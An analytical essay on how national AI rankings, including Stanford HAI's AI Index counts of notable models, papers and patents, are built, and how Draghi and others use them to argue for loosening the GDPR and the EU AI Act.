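# National AI rankings as an argument against regulation: what the counts measure and whether they changed the rules

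## The argument from national counts to looser rules

National AI rankings compare countries by the number of AI models their companies and universities release, papers and patents their researchers produce, and AI products their regulators approve. Most of the model counts that politicians quote come from the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). A figure cited to show who is ahead is a scoreboard statistic. American and European officials, companies and trade associations use these figures to argue that regulation is making their country or bloc fall behind and that lawmakers should loosen it.

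Mario Draghi gave a compact version of the argument on 16 September 2025. Draghi is an economist who led the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and was prime minister of Italy in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked him for a report on Europe's competitiveness. He delivered it in September 2024, and a year later the Commission held a conference in Brussels to review progress. His speech there, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), opened its policy part with technology. After some good news about planned computing centres and rising adoption, he said that the gaps were stark. In the previous year the US had produced 40 large foundation models, China 15 and the EU "just 3". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose system, like the ones behind chatbots, that developers adapt to many tasks.)

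Draghi then named regulation as one of three areas where Europe needed more ambition. He wanted "a radical simplification of GDPR", the EU's data protection law, including the extra requirements that member states add to it. He argued that training AI models takes vast amounts of public web data, and that doubt about when the law permits its use causes expensive delays. He added that the GDPR had raised data costs for EU firms by about 20% relative to American ones, a figure from an economics working paper. He called the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, "another source of uncertainty" and asked the EU to pause the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, until it better understood the drawbacks.

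He used the count again on 1 December in a speech at the Politecnico di Milano, which LaPresse reported in *EU risks stagnation if it does not bridge the gap* (2025). He linked it to productivity, saying that European productivity growth had fallen to about half the American rate, that almost all of the divergence came from the technology sector, and that AI was repeating the pattern.

In his Brussels speech, Draghi did not say outright that the GDPR or the AI Act explains the difference between 40 and 3. He gave the count a few paragraphs before his demands, and the listener connects them. The harm he attributed to data law was slower deployment of models to users, whereas the count is of models made. He also named other handicaps, which were thin early-stage funding, research money spread over too many projects, 27 sets of company rules, natural gas at nearly four times the American price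 and industrial electricity at more than double.

A footnoted version of the claim, *One year after the Draghi report* (2025), attributes the count to the 2024 AI Index, which came out in April of the year the figures cover. The figures are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), which counts "notable AI models" and lists the three under Europe, not the EU.

### The rules in question

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It governs what anyone may do with the personal data of people in the EU, across all industries and company sizes. People can see the data an organisation holds on them, have it corrected or erased, or object to its use. Organisations must keep the data secure and in some cases report breaches. The Council of the European Union's *The general data protection regulation* explains that an independent authority enforces the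 law in each member state. A company active in several countries deals with the authority where it has its main establishment, and a European Data Protection Board works to keep the national authorities consistent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three principles matter most for AI. An organisation needs one of a limited set of legal grounds to process personal data, must collect it for a stated purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Copying a large part of the web to train a model, for uses nobody has yet thought of, is hard to reconcile with any of them.

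The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Before such products can go on sale, they must meet heavy requirements on risk assessment, data quality, activity logs, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, while spam filters and video games face no new duties. Makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, must follow separate rules on transparency and copyright, and makers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce those risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, the bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose rules followed in August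 2025. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The part of the Act that Draghi wanted to pause therefore governs CV-sorting software and surgical robots, but he counted foundation models. He had little complaint about the codes of practice, which grew out of the rules for model makers, and said they had "clarified responsibilities". High-risk rules could still hurt model makers indirectly, by shrinking the market for products built on their models, but he did not make that argument.

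The United States, first in Draghi's count, has no general federal statute on AI. Federal agencies apply older laws to it, and presidents steer the agencies by executive order. The states can and do pass their own AI laws, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) described regulation as moving "to the states". Congress could override, or preempt, those laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred state regulation of AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China, as the law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In the American version of the argument, then, the danger is losing a lead. The moratorium never became law.

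### Four steps

Taken apart, the argument has four steps:

1. The count. Someone counts models, papers, patents or approvals by country.
2. The lag claim. The count shows that one country or bloc is behind another.
3. The causal claim. Regulation produced the lag.
4. The remedy. Looser regulation would close it.

Each of these statements can be false while the others are true. The count can be wrong because of a mistake in the tally or because a speaker changes the labels when citing it, as when "notable" models become "large foundation" models and Europe becomes the EU. Even if the count is wrong, Europe might still trail, and a better count might show it.

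Even when the count is accurate, a country with fewer models may not be lagging. Directly after giving the figures of 40 notable models for the US, 15 for China and three for Europe, Stanford HAI reports that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in quality. The gap on two standard tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), shrank from double digits in 2023 to near zero in 2024. This helps Europe less, because a bloc with only three notable models has few chances of having one among the best. A better defence of Europe is that a count of models leaves out its strengths. Draghi called AI applications in particular industries more critical than raw supercomputing power, and noted that European firms hold over half the world market in industrial automation.

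No duty under the AI Act applied in 2024, the year of the count. Companies may have held back because they expected the law, but that would need separate evidence. The GDPR had applied for six years by then, so its timing fits the causal claim, but so does the timing of several other possible causes. Benizri and Fakirova (2024), in *Is Europe About to Slow the Pace on Digital Regulations?*, cite Draghi's 2024 finding that among the leading software and internet companies, EU firms account for 7% of research and development spending and American firms for 71%. This tenfold difference in spending would explain much of the thirteenfold difference in models, even if privacy law had no effect. A defender of the causal claim can reply that regulation is one reason why EU spending is so low. Draghi's report does list compliance costs among the causes of Europe's slow productivity growth, alongside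 weak private investment in start-ups, but comparing total spending cannot show how much each contributed.

Looser rules can fail to close the gap even if regulation did cause it. American companies must also obey the GDPR when they handle Europeans' data, so a looser GDPR helps them too, and they have more money to take advantage of it. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded the organisation noyb, made this objection to the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. He called it "a gift to U.S. Big Tech", as IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* reported. Some supporters of looser rules doubt the package for a different reason. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that it leaves enforcement unchanged, and predicts that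 the authorities that stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" will read the new exemptions just as narrowly.

Loosening a rule can help firms even when the rule did not cause their trouble, much as a tax cut can help a company that is losing money because of a bad product. A flaw in the causal claim therefore shows only that the ranking is no reason to simplify the GDPR, not that the GDPR is well designed or that simplifying it would be a mistake.

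### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

The European version of the argument has supporters well beyond Draghi. Benizri and Fakirova record that Elon Musk called Draghi's 2024 critique accurate and that DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, backed it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the Digital Omnibus and asked for "bolder action". Governments disagree. Stieffatre reports in *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* that Germany wanted to amend the GDPR and brought France along, while Slovenia, Estonia and Austria saw no need for further changes.

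US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI warned in a submission to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Abiri quotes both, and neither quotation contains a count. The fear of falling behind predates the statistics and extends beyond them, but speakers can use them to put a number on it.

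The strongest argument for looser rules is that regulation is a real cause of Europe's lag in AI, though not necessarily the main one, and the cheapest to remove. A company that trains a large model needs huge quantities of web text, which is full of personal data. European law leaves it unclear when the company may use that data, and authorities in different member states interpret key concepts differently. Large firms can pay lawyers to deal with the uncertainty, while a start-up may give up or move. Europe's energy prices and shallow capital markets also hold it back, but fixing them will take years and a great deal of money. Regulation, in Draghi's words, is where the EU "can act fastest and most decisively".

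Opponents say looser rules would bring a certain loss for a doubtful gain. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a network of European digital-rights groups, argues that simplification should strengthen people's rights and that the safest course is to reject the package entirely. Abiri argues on strategic grounds that a country that dropped its safeguards to gain speed would give up something lasting for a lead of a few months. He cites the AI Index to show that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can attract investment, because companies dislike uncertainty more than obligations.

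Abiri compares AI to the car industry, where he says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Draghi used cars in the same Brussels speech to argue nearly the reverse. He said the EU's 2035 deadline for zero-emission cars was meant to set off investment and innovation in Europe but had not done so. Both can be right, since Tesla is American and BYD is Chinese, but then the example is weak evidence on whether strict European rules help European companies. Abiri also has to explain why so few notable models come from Europe if capabilities spread within months, whether or not the reason is law.

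### Why counts persuade

Draghi needed only one sentence and three numbers to make his point. People can see that 40 is more than 3 without understanding how a model works or what the GDPR requires. The unit is the same for every country, so the counts are easy to rank, and the ranking shows who is last. New counts come out every year, which gives speakers a current figure and a trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the US in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe. The source is also a university with no obvious stake in European data law.

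Officials also like measurable targets. Von der Leyen has said that "only what gets measured gets done". Markeviciute (2025) quotes this line with approval in *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, then complains that the Commission had published no proper table of its own progress. The benefits of regulation are harder to measure. No annual report ranks countries by how many data breaches their rules prevented, or how many job applicants those rules saved from rejection by a faulty program. A minister weighing a rule against a ranking therefore has a number for the rule's drawbacks but usually none for its benefits.

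People tend to drop qualifications when they repeat a figure. The 2026 AI Index warns that its notable models are picked by hand and that the list is not a census. Stanford HAI also publishes a shorter edition for policymakers, *AI Index 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), which it describes as a selective summary. By the time the 2024 count reached Brussels, it had lost the word "notable" and the remark about Chinese quality that came straight after it.

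## What counts of AI model releases measure

The figures of 40, 15 and three that Draghi quoted in Brussels come from a database of AI models maintained by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning. Epoch AI marks some of the models as notable, and Stanford HAI counts these by country and reports the totals in the AI Index. Both organisations publish their rules, which help to explain why Europe's total appeared to fall by more than four-fifths in one year and why China's appeared to double in the next.

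### From one release to a national total

One of the three European models was Mistral Large 2, which the French company Mistral AI released in July 2024. Epoch AI's staff learn of such releases from the news, laboratories' announcements and results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch AI also runs an automated web search every week. To enter the database, a model must have reliable documentation, learn from data, and exist as a trained system, not only in theory.

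Most entries go no further. In November 2026 Epoch AI had marked 1,128 of its 3,731 models as notable, or 30%. Under Epoch AI's current criteria, a model needs only one of the following:

- more than 5,000 academic citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally on a recognised benchmark;
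- historical significance of the same order;
- a decision by Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as models that pass the other tests.

The counts depend on judgement in several places. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast, which its makers had compared with existing forecasts on a weather database. They may admit a model simply because it is the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance.

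Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) credits a country with a model if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there. A model whose paper has authors in Paris, Toronto and Boston therefore adds one each to the counts for France, Canada and the United States. Mistral Large 2 added one to France's count and one to Europe's. It was one of three notable models from Mistral in 2024, and those three made up the entire count for both France and Europe that year.

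Every model counts equally, whatever its size, quality or number of users. The counts include models that the public cannot use. Developers kept about ten of the 61 notable models of 2024 to themselves or to selected partners. Because the counts assign models to countries by author, launching a model late in Europe, or never launching it there, does not change any country's total.

### Criteria that move

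Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in early 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no test of training cost. The threshold is now 5,000, but Epoch AI's main data page still gave 1,000 in 2026 and its documentation changelog does not record the increase, so outsiders cannot tell when it happened.

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index showed 51 notable models for 2018. A year later, the Index showed 37 for 2018, and the totals for 2017, 2019 and 2020 had also shrunk. Late discoveries can only add models to a past year. A higher citation threshold may explain the drop, since it would remove models, especially older academic ones, few of which could qualify on cost or users. Epoch AI may also have corrected individual entries, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

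The cost threshold also rises as the richest companies spend more. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) estimated that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. One per cent of GPT-4's cost is less than $1 million, so the $1 million minimum applies. One per cent of Gemini Ultra's cost is $1.9 million. A model that cost $1.5 million to train would therefore meet the threshold after GPT-4 but not after Gemini Ultra, unless it qualified some other way. A country whose laboratories spend the same amount every year will slowly drop off the list.

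Counts of recent models may also be incomplete, because Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add less prominent ones. Its coverage is best for language and image models made since 2018 and probably worse in fields such as audio generation. In an analysis of data from January 2025, Epoch AI noted that Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable, and that its coverage of them might be worse because its staff find Chinese-language documents harder to search. Its team had made a special effort to close that gap. A later edition may therefore list more Chinese models because China built more or because Epoch AI found more.

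### Three editions

The headline totals look like a time series, and people read them as one.

| AI Index edition | Year counted | All notable models | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 89 | 61 | 15 | 21 (EU), 25 (EU and UK) |
| 2025 | 2024 | 61 | 40 | 15 | 3 (whole continent) |
| 2026, chapter | 2025 | 95 | 50 | 30 | 2 (whole continent) |
| 2026, web page | 2025 | not given | 59 | 35 | not given |

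Europe's figure fell from 21 to three between the first two editions, but the two numbers cover different areas. The 21 was the total for the EU, whereas in the 2025 edition Stanford HAI used the United Nations' list of European countries, which includes the UK, Switzerland and Norway. The wider area should have raised the count, so the comparison understates the fall. The total for the EU and the UK together went from 25 to three.

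The GDPR was the same in both years, so it cannot by itself explain such a drop. Some of the fall must be real, since the American total also shrank by a third. Stanford HAI suggested that training runs had become larger and new approaches harder to develop. The mix of developers on the list also changed. In 2023, universities produced 15 of the 89 notable models alone and another 21 with companies, together two-fifths of the total. In 2024, they produced none of the 61 alone and five with companies. Stanford HAI warned readers not to take the zero literally, because academic papers may need years to be recognized.

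Each joint paper can earn a credit for several countries, so a shortage of joint papers would lower the counts most for countries that take part in many of them. For 2023 the ten countries with the most models had 109 credits between them, although Epoch AI had listed only 89 models, so at least 20 of the credits were repeats. For 2024 the seven countries on Stanford HAI's chart had 62 credits for 61 models. European countries were probably among those that lost most from this change, but Stanford HAI did not publish how many of Europe's 25 credits came from shared models, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was real and how much the method produced.

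The other problem is that the counts for past years change. Epoch AI keeps adding models to them, and Stanford HAI warns in each edition that its totals may not match the previous ones. The total for 2023 was 89 in the 2024 edition, 105 in the next and 119 in the one after that. The total for 2024 was 61 when Stanford HAI copied the data on 17 March 2025 and 98 when it copied the data again on 12 February 2026. Draghi's numbers for 2024 were 40, 15 and three, which add up to 58. He could not have known in September 2025 that the list would grow by more than half, but anyone who quotes his numbers today is quoting an early, partial count.

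China's share of that partial count was especially low. Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter gives 50 new models for the US and 30 for China in 2025, and says the number fell in every major region. For both to have fallen, the revised 2024 totals must be at least 51 and 31. China's 2024 count had therefore at least doubled from the 15 first reported, because more of that year's models had been added to the database. The Next Web (2026) compared the two editions directly and reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the previous year while America's grew more modestly, but both had declined in Stanford HAI's revised data.

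The 2025 totals have also changed. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, but the same sentence on the chapter's web page gives 59 and 35. The page does not explain the difference, which most likely comes from a newer copy of the database. The ratio is about 1.7 American models for each Chinese one in both versions. Ratios within one snapshot seem more reliable than totals, and much more reliable than comparisons between editions.

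### How "notable" became "large foundation"

Epoch AI called the models it counted "notable", and Stanford HAI kept the term. Draghi's speech referred to "large foundation models", which are a different category. Stanford HAI had explained in the 2024 edition of its AI Index that many foundation models are notable, but not every notable model is a foundation model. AlphaGeometry, one of its examples of a notable model, only solves geometry problems.

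"Large" does not fit well either. One reasonable definition is the AI Act's threshold for extra duties on the biggest models, which is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Training a model at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models a month above that size in 2024, or roughly 24 worldwide, far fewer than the 40 Draghi gave for the United States alone.

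The footnote in *One year after the Draghi report* cites the wrong edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index. It points to the 2024 edition, which counted 61 notable models for the US, 21 for the EU and 15 for China. Stanford HAI remarked that the EU and the UK together had overtaken China for the first time since 2019.

The 2024 edition also counts foundation models specifically, using a separate Stanford database. For 2023 it lists 109 from the US, 20 from China and 15 from the EU and the UK together, of which eight were British and seven from the EU. The US led the EU that year by about three to one in notable models and by nearly 16 to one in foundation models. France had eight notable models and one foundation model. Stanford HAI cautioned that the foundation model database might miss models from countries such as South Korea and China, and it left the foundation model count out of the research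 chapter of the 2025 edition.

The mislabelling did not create the European lag, and an actual count of foundation models for 2023 would have supported Draghi's argument even more strongly. His use of "EU" in place of "Europe" did not make the figure wrong either, since all three models were French. But the wrong label and footnote made the statistic hard to check, and hid from listeners that a different edition and a different definition gave very different gaps.

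The wording kept changing as the figures were repeated outside Brussels. LaPresse's (2025) English report of Draghi's speech in Milan that December used the phrase "major fundamental models". Early the next year, Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) opened their Euronews article, *AI power play*, with the same three numbers but no year, writing that the US had produced 40 AI foundation models, China 15 and "all of Europe combined" three. Without a year, the figures read as all-time totals, and as totals they are badly wrong, since France alone had eight notable models in 2023. They then blame policy burdens and fragmented markets for Europe's position, so readers get the lag claim in its most extreme form just before the causal claim.

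### Per head, per company and in London

National totals compare countries of very different sizes. Dividing the 2026 chapter's figures for 2025 by rounded populations gives another order.

| Place | Notable models, 2025 | Population (millions) | Models per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 340 | 14.7 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| South Korea | 5 | 52 | 9.6 |
| Canada | 1 | 41 | 2.4 |
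| China | 30 | 1,410 | 2.1 |
| France | 1 | 68 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 69 | 1.4 |

Per head, the US stays first and China drops from second to fifth, though China would pass Canada again if it were credited with the web page's 35 models. Hong Kong comes second with a single model, which shows how little a per-head figure means when the count is so small. Europe still does poorly after adjusting for population. France and the UK are last on this list, and the EU as a whole, with one model for some 450 million people, has a far lower rate than either.

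The national ranking depends largely on how many models a few companies release. In 2025, OpenAI had 19 notable models, Google 12, Anthropic seven and xAI five. If Stanford HAI credited all of them to the United States, these four companies made 43 of the 50 American models. In China, Alibaba alone made 11 of 30. OpenAI's total for the year before, reported in the 2025 edition, was seven. Epoch AI prefers to list only the version of a model that used the most computing power, but it lists other versions if they are notable in their own right, so a company that releases many distinct versions in a year scores higher than one that releases a single excellent model. A country can therefore rise or fall several places because one company changed how it releases models.

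Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models as Google's when it ranks organisations. When it ranks countries, its written rule should credit the UK with every model that has an author at a London institution. The UK's totals are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of that rule. It had one notable model in 2025 and none in the 2025 edition, which covers 2024 and lists three European models, all French.

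The underlying data may explain this. Epoch AI records the country of the organisation that made the model, not of each author, and labels some organisations "Multinational". If Stanford HAI uses that field, DeepMind's models would be counted under the US or under no country. The country totals for 2025 add up to 89, although Epoch AI had 95 models. The other six may belong to countries that Stanford HAI left off its chart, or they may have no country.

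The choice of which country to credit for Google's models affects the UK's count more than the EU's. If all 12 of Google's 2025 models had also been credited to the UK, the UK would have had up to 13 models and Europe up to 14, seven times Europe's published figure. If they had been credited to the UK instead of the US, the US total would have fallen to 38. The EU's total would still have been one, because the UK has left the EU. London also somewhat weakens the claim that regulation caused Europe's low count, because one of the world's leading laboratories grew up there under the GDPR and still works under a British version of it. Google's money is an obvious reason the laboratory could do so, so its success does not show that the law is harmless.

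### A real concentration at the frontier

Despite its defects, the count reflects a real US and Chinese lead. The two countries had 55 of 61 notable models for 2024 and 80 of 95 for 2025, and no plausible correction removes them from the top two places in either year. They also lead Europe on measures that do not depend on who decides what is notable.

Training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model, depends less on judgment than a count of notable models does, and it tracks spending. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated compute of Epoch AI's notable models and finds that the US and China account for nearly all of it. He divides a shared model equally among its countries, which avoids the double counting in the AI Index. His total covers only models that Epoch AI chose and for which it has an estimate. Epoch AI considers its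 "confident" estimates right to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Europe is too far behind the two leaders for errors of that size to close the gap. They could matter for the smaller gap between the US and China, especially as the big American companies no longer publish the compute they use.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) has no notability test and counts every model trained with more than 10²³ operations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. This fixed threshold is more transparent than a panel's judgement, but more ordinary models cross it as computing gets cheaper. A model with authors in several countries again counts once for each country.

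Epoch AI tracked the compute of the ten largest language models at each date, inside and outside China. Since late 2021, it had grown about 2.9 times a year for the Chinese models and 4.8 times a year for the others. At that pace, as of January 2025, China needed about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached. An equally defensible way of fitting the trend gives a year and a half.

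Tests of quality show a much smaller gap between the US and China than model counts do. The Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, which produces chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The US had 67% more notable models than China at the time.

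Mistral, which made all of Europe's models in Draghi's figure, scored 1,416 points on Arena. Voters would prefer the leading American model to Mistral's best about 62% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming disadvantage. Mistral was eight points behind the Chinese company DeepSeek and 81 ahead of Meta, which had three notable models in 2025. Arena scores are an imperfect measure of quality. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can tune models to the site's voters, and pleasant chat answers are a poor guide to how well a model does long technical work. Still, the scores are evidence against treating the 40-to-three count as a measure of how much worse European models are.

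They do less to answer Draghi's worry about how many companies Europe has at the frontier. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's chart of leading developers had four American companies in the lead, two Chinese companies behind them, and Mistral as the only European company. Europe and its place in the rankings therefore depend on how well Mistral does. One more notable release from Mistral in 2025 would have raised Europe's total from two to three.

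## What counts of papers and patents measure

Papers and patents are far more numerous than notable models. In 2024 researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in English and patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents, so no single company can determine a country's rank. There are also too many documents for people to read, so software identifies the ones about AI and databases supply their countries. Both leave gaps that are large compared with the differences between countries.

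### Papers without a country

Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 260 million research publications. It keeps the English-language papers that OpenAlex files under computer science and runs a program called the CSO Classifier on their titles and abstracts. The program searches for some 15,000 computing topics, 2,369 of them in AI, first by exact wording and then by similarity of meaning. The count therefore leaves out a paper on tumour detection that OpenAlex files under medicine, as well as any paper written only in Chinese.

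OpenAlex assigns a paper to the countries of its authors' institutions. If the paper does not state the institutions, OpenAlex may infer them from the authors' other recent work. As with models, each country gets one count per paper, however many of its researchers took part.

For 2024 this procedure attributes 17.8% of AI papers to China, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India, 7.3% to the United States and 17.1% to the rest of the world. The largest share, 39.3%, is classed as "unknown" because OpenAlex has no usable institution for those papers.

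China leads Europe by 6.7 percentage points and the US by 10.5, and Europe leads the US by 3.8. The unknown share is almost four times the widest of these gaps and exceeds the combined shares of China, Europe and the US (36.1%). If the unknown papers came from the same countries in the same proportions as the known ones, China would have 29%, Europe 18% and the US 12%, and the order would not change. If 40% of them were European and 20% Chinese, Europe would be first. A split that uneven is unlikely, but a much less uneven one would be enough to put the US ahead of Europe.

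Publishers are the most likely cause of the gap. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles and found that OpenAlex listed authors' institutions for 95% of those from 2023 but only 61% of those from 2025, with the decline starting in 2024. Elsevier and Springer Nature do not pass this information to Crossref, the registry that many catalogues draw on. Wiley does, and its coverage held steady. In the newest version of OpenAlex, only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution listed. Jahn's sample covers all subjects, not AI alone, but he warned users of his own library dashboard against relying on country data from 2024 onwards.

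Missing country data also distorts trends. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of AI papers fell by three percentage points in 2024, a drop of nearly a third. When the share of papers with no known country jumps, the shares of known countries shrink even if nobody publishes less, so missing data probably explains some of that fall.

A different way of counting papers in the same database gives China a much larger share. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex's own AI and machine-learning labels and split the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. A paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French gives the US four-sixths and the others a sixth each. In Hung's provisional data for 2025, China had nearly 36% of AI papers, about twice Stanford HAI's figure for 2024, and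 the US and the 27 EU countries together had less than 25%. Most of the difference from Stanford HAI's figure for China seems to come from the unknown papers, since leaving them out raises that figure to 29%.

### The most-cited papers

A count of papers gives a minor paper the same weight as a famous one, so Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. For 2024 the US has 46, China 41, Hong Kong 15, Australia 14 and the UK nine. In 2021 the US had 64 and China 33. The top ten places together have 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024 because many papers have authors in more than one country.

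Staff choose this list by hand from the 150 papers with the most citations in OpenAlex, and they assign each organisation to the country of its headquarters. A paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as American here, and as Chinese in the count of all papers. Joint papers between China and the US also fit poorly in a ranking of rivals, because each one adds one to both countries' counts. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reports a matching experiment in which the two countries' joint papers had more impact than those each produced without the other.

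China received 20.6% of citations to all AI papers from 2024, Europe 19.5% and the US 12.6%. Dividing each region's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.8 for Europe, 1.7 for the US and 1.2 for China. By this rough measure, the average European paper is cited about as often as the average American one, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Europe lags in AI.

Citation counts are biased because researchers tend to cite their compatriots. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measures this home bias in 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 fields. It takes the share of a country's citations that come from home and subtracts the country's share of the world's publications, which is roughly what the home share would be if nationality made no difference. For China, 57.2% of citations came from home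 against a benchmark of about 15%, a home bias of 42.3 points and the highest of any country. For the US, the home share was 37.1% and the benchmark about 21%, a bias of 15.9 points. After correction for home bias, China fell from second place in total citations to fourth, behind the US, the UK and Germany.

The correction may go too far, because a country's papers can also look over-cited at home when foreign researchers cite them too little. Earlier work on chemistry by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, suggests that American researchers persistently under-cite Chinese papers, but not those from other leading chemistry nations. If foreign researchers overlook good Chinese work, a corrected ranking penalises China for it. The correction also relies on journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

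Which country leads in the quality of AI papers depends on how quality is measured. Hung finds that China has recently led in high-impact papers as well as in volume, whereas the US still leads in Stanford HAI's top 100.

### From application to count

An inventor applies to a patent office, which grants a patent if its examiners find that the invention is new and of a kind the law protects. The patent is valid only in that office's territory, so a company that wants protection in several markets files in each. The resulting documents about one invention form a patent family. When a later patent refers to an earlier one, the earlier patent receives a forward citation, which researchers use as a rough sign of influence.

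Stanford HAI counts granted patents, including each family only once. It machine-translates titles and abstracts that are not in English, then searches a European Patent Office database for AI keywords and technical codes. It credits each family to the country whose office granted the first patent, wherever the inventor lives. If a German company's first patent on an invention comes from the American office, the family counts toward the American total.

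In 2024 China had 74.2% of AI patents on this count (roughly 98,000), the US 12.1% (roughly 15,900) and Europe about 3% (roughly 3,900). In 2015 the US had 42.8%.

Crediting patents to the country of the patent office produces some odd results. Switzerland has more AI authors and inventors per head than any other country in the 2026 AI Index, at 110.5 per 100,000 people, but it comes last on the chart of AI patents per head, at 0.21 per 100,000. Swiss inventors probably file at larger offices. Luxembourg ranks second on the same chart with about 80 patents.

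*Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 90% of applications at the Chinese patent office were domestic, against 48% at the American one. Some of the American total belongs to Europeans, Koreans and Japanese, so counting by inventor instead of by office would probably raise Europe's share, though not to anywhere near China's.

The method used to identify AI patents also makes a large difference. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model on patents that American officials had labelled by hand. About 97% of the patents the model flags are about AI, and it finds about 91% of all AI patents. The official American classifier scores around 40% on both measures. According to *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre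 on the Chinese economy, the new method gives 183,302 Chinese AI patents and 48,197 American ones for 2023. That puts China's lead at just under four to one, compared with about six to one in Stanford HAI's figures for 2024. The two counts also differ in other ways. For example, Fang and colleagues count the grants of each office, so an invention patented in both countries appears twice.

AI patents make up 20–21% of all patents in both China and the United States. China has nearly four times as many AI patents because it grants nearly four times as many patents overall, so the gap is not a sign of a particular strength in AI.

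### Who cites whose patents

China leads in AI patents granted, but the US leads in forward citations to them. The US has 51.9% of these citations, China 29.8% and Europe 4.2%. Stanford HAI compares the US figure with the country's 12.1% share of patents, but the citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and the 12.1% is for 2024 alone. China's share of patents over the whole period must be lower than its 74.2% share in 2024, because it had less than a fifth of the grants a decade ago. Many of its patents are also too new to have been cited much.

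A fairer comparison measures how long patents take to receive their first citation. Stanford HAI estimates this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival. For each month after publication, it divides the number of patents that receive their first citation (d) by the number still uncited and under observation (n). The fraction left uncited after any period is the product of the terms 1 − d/n for every month so far. A patent published last year is included only for the months it has existed, so newer patents are not penalized for having had less time to be cited. After ten years, 19% of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 32% of Japanese, 35% of European, 42% of South Korean and 44% of Chinese ones.

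The higher citation rate of American patents is reasonable evidence that the typical American patent has more influence, but some of the difference comes from citation customs. American patents tend to cite more earlier patents than Chinese ones do, and patents everywhere disproportionately cite those from their own country, so an American patent is more likely to be cited. Stanford HAI acknowledges both effects and notes that researchers have questioned whether citations track technological impact at all.

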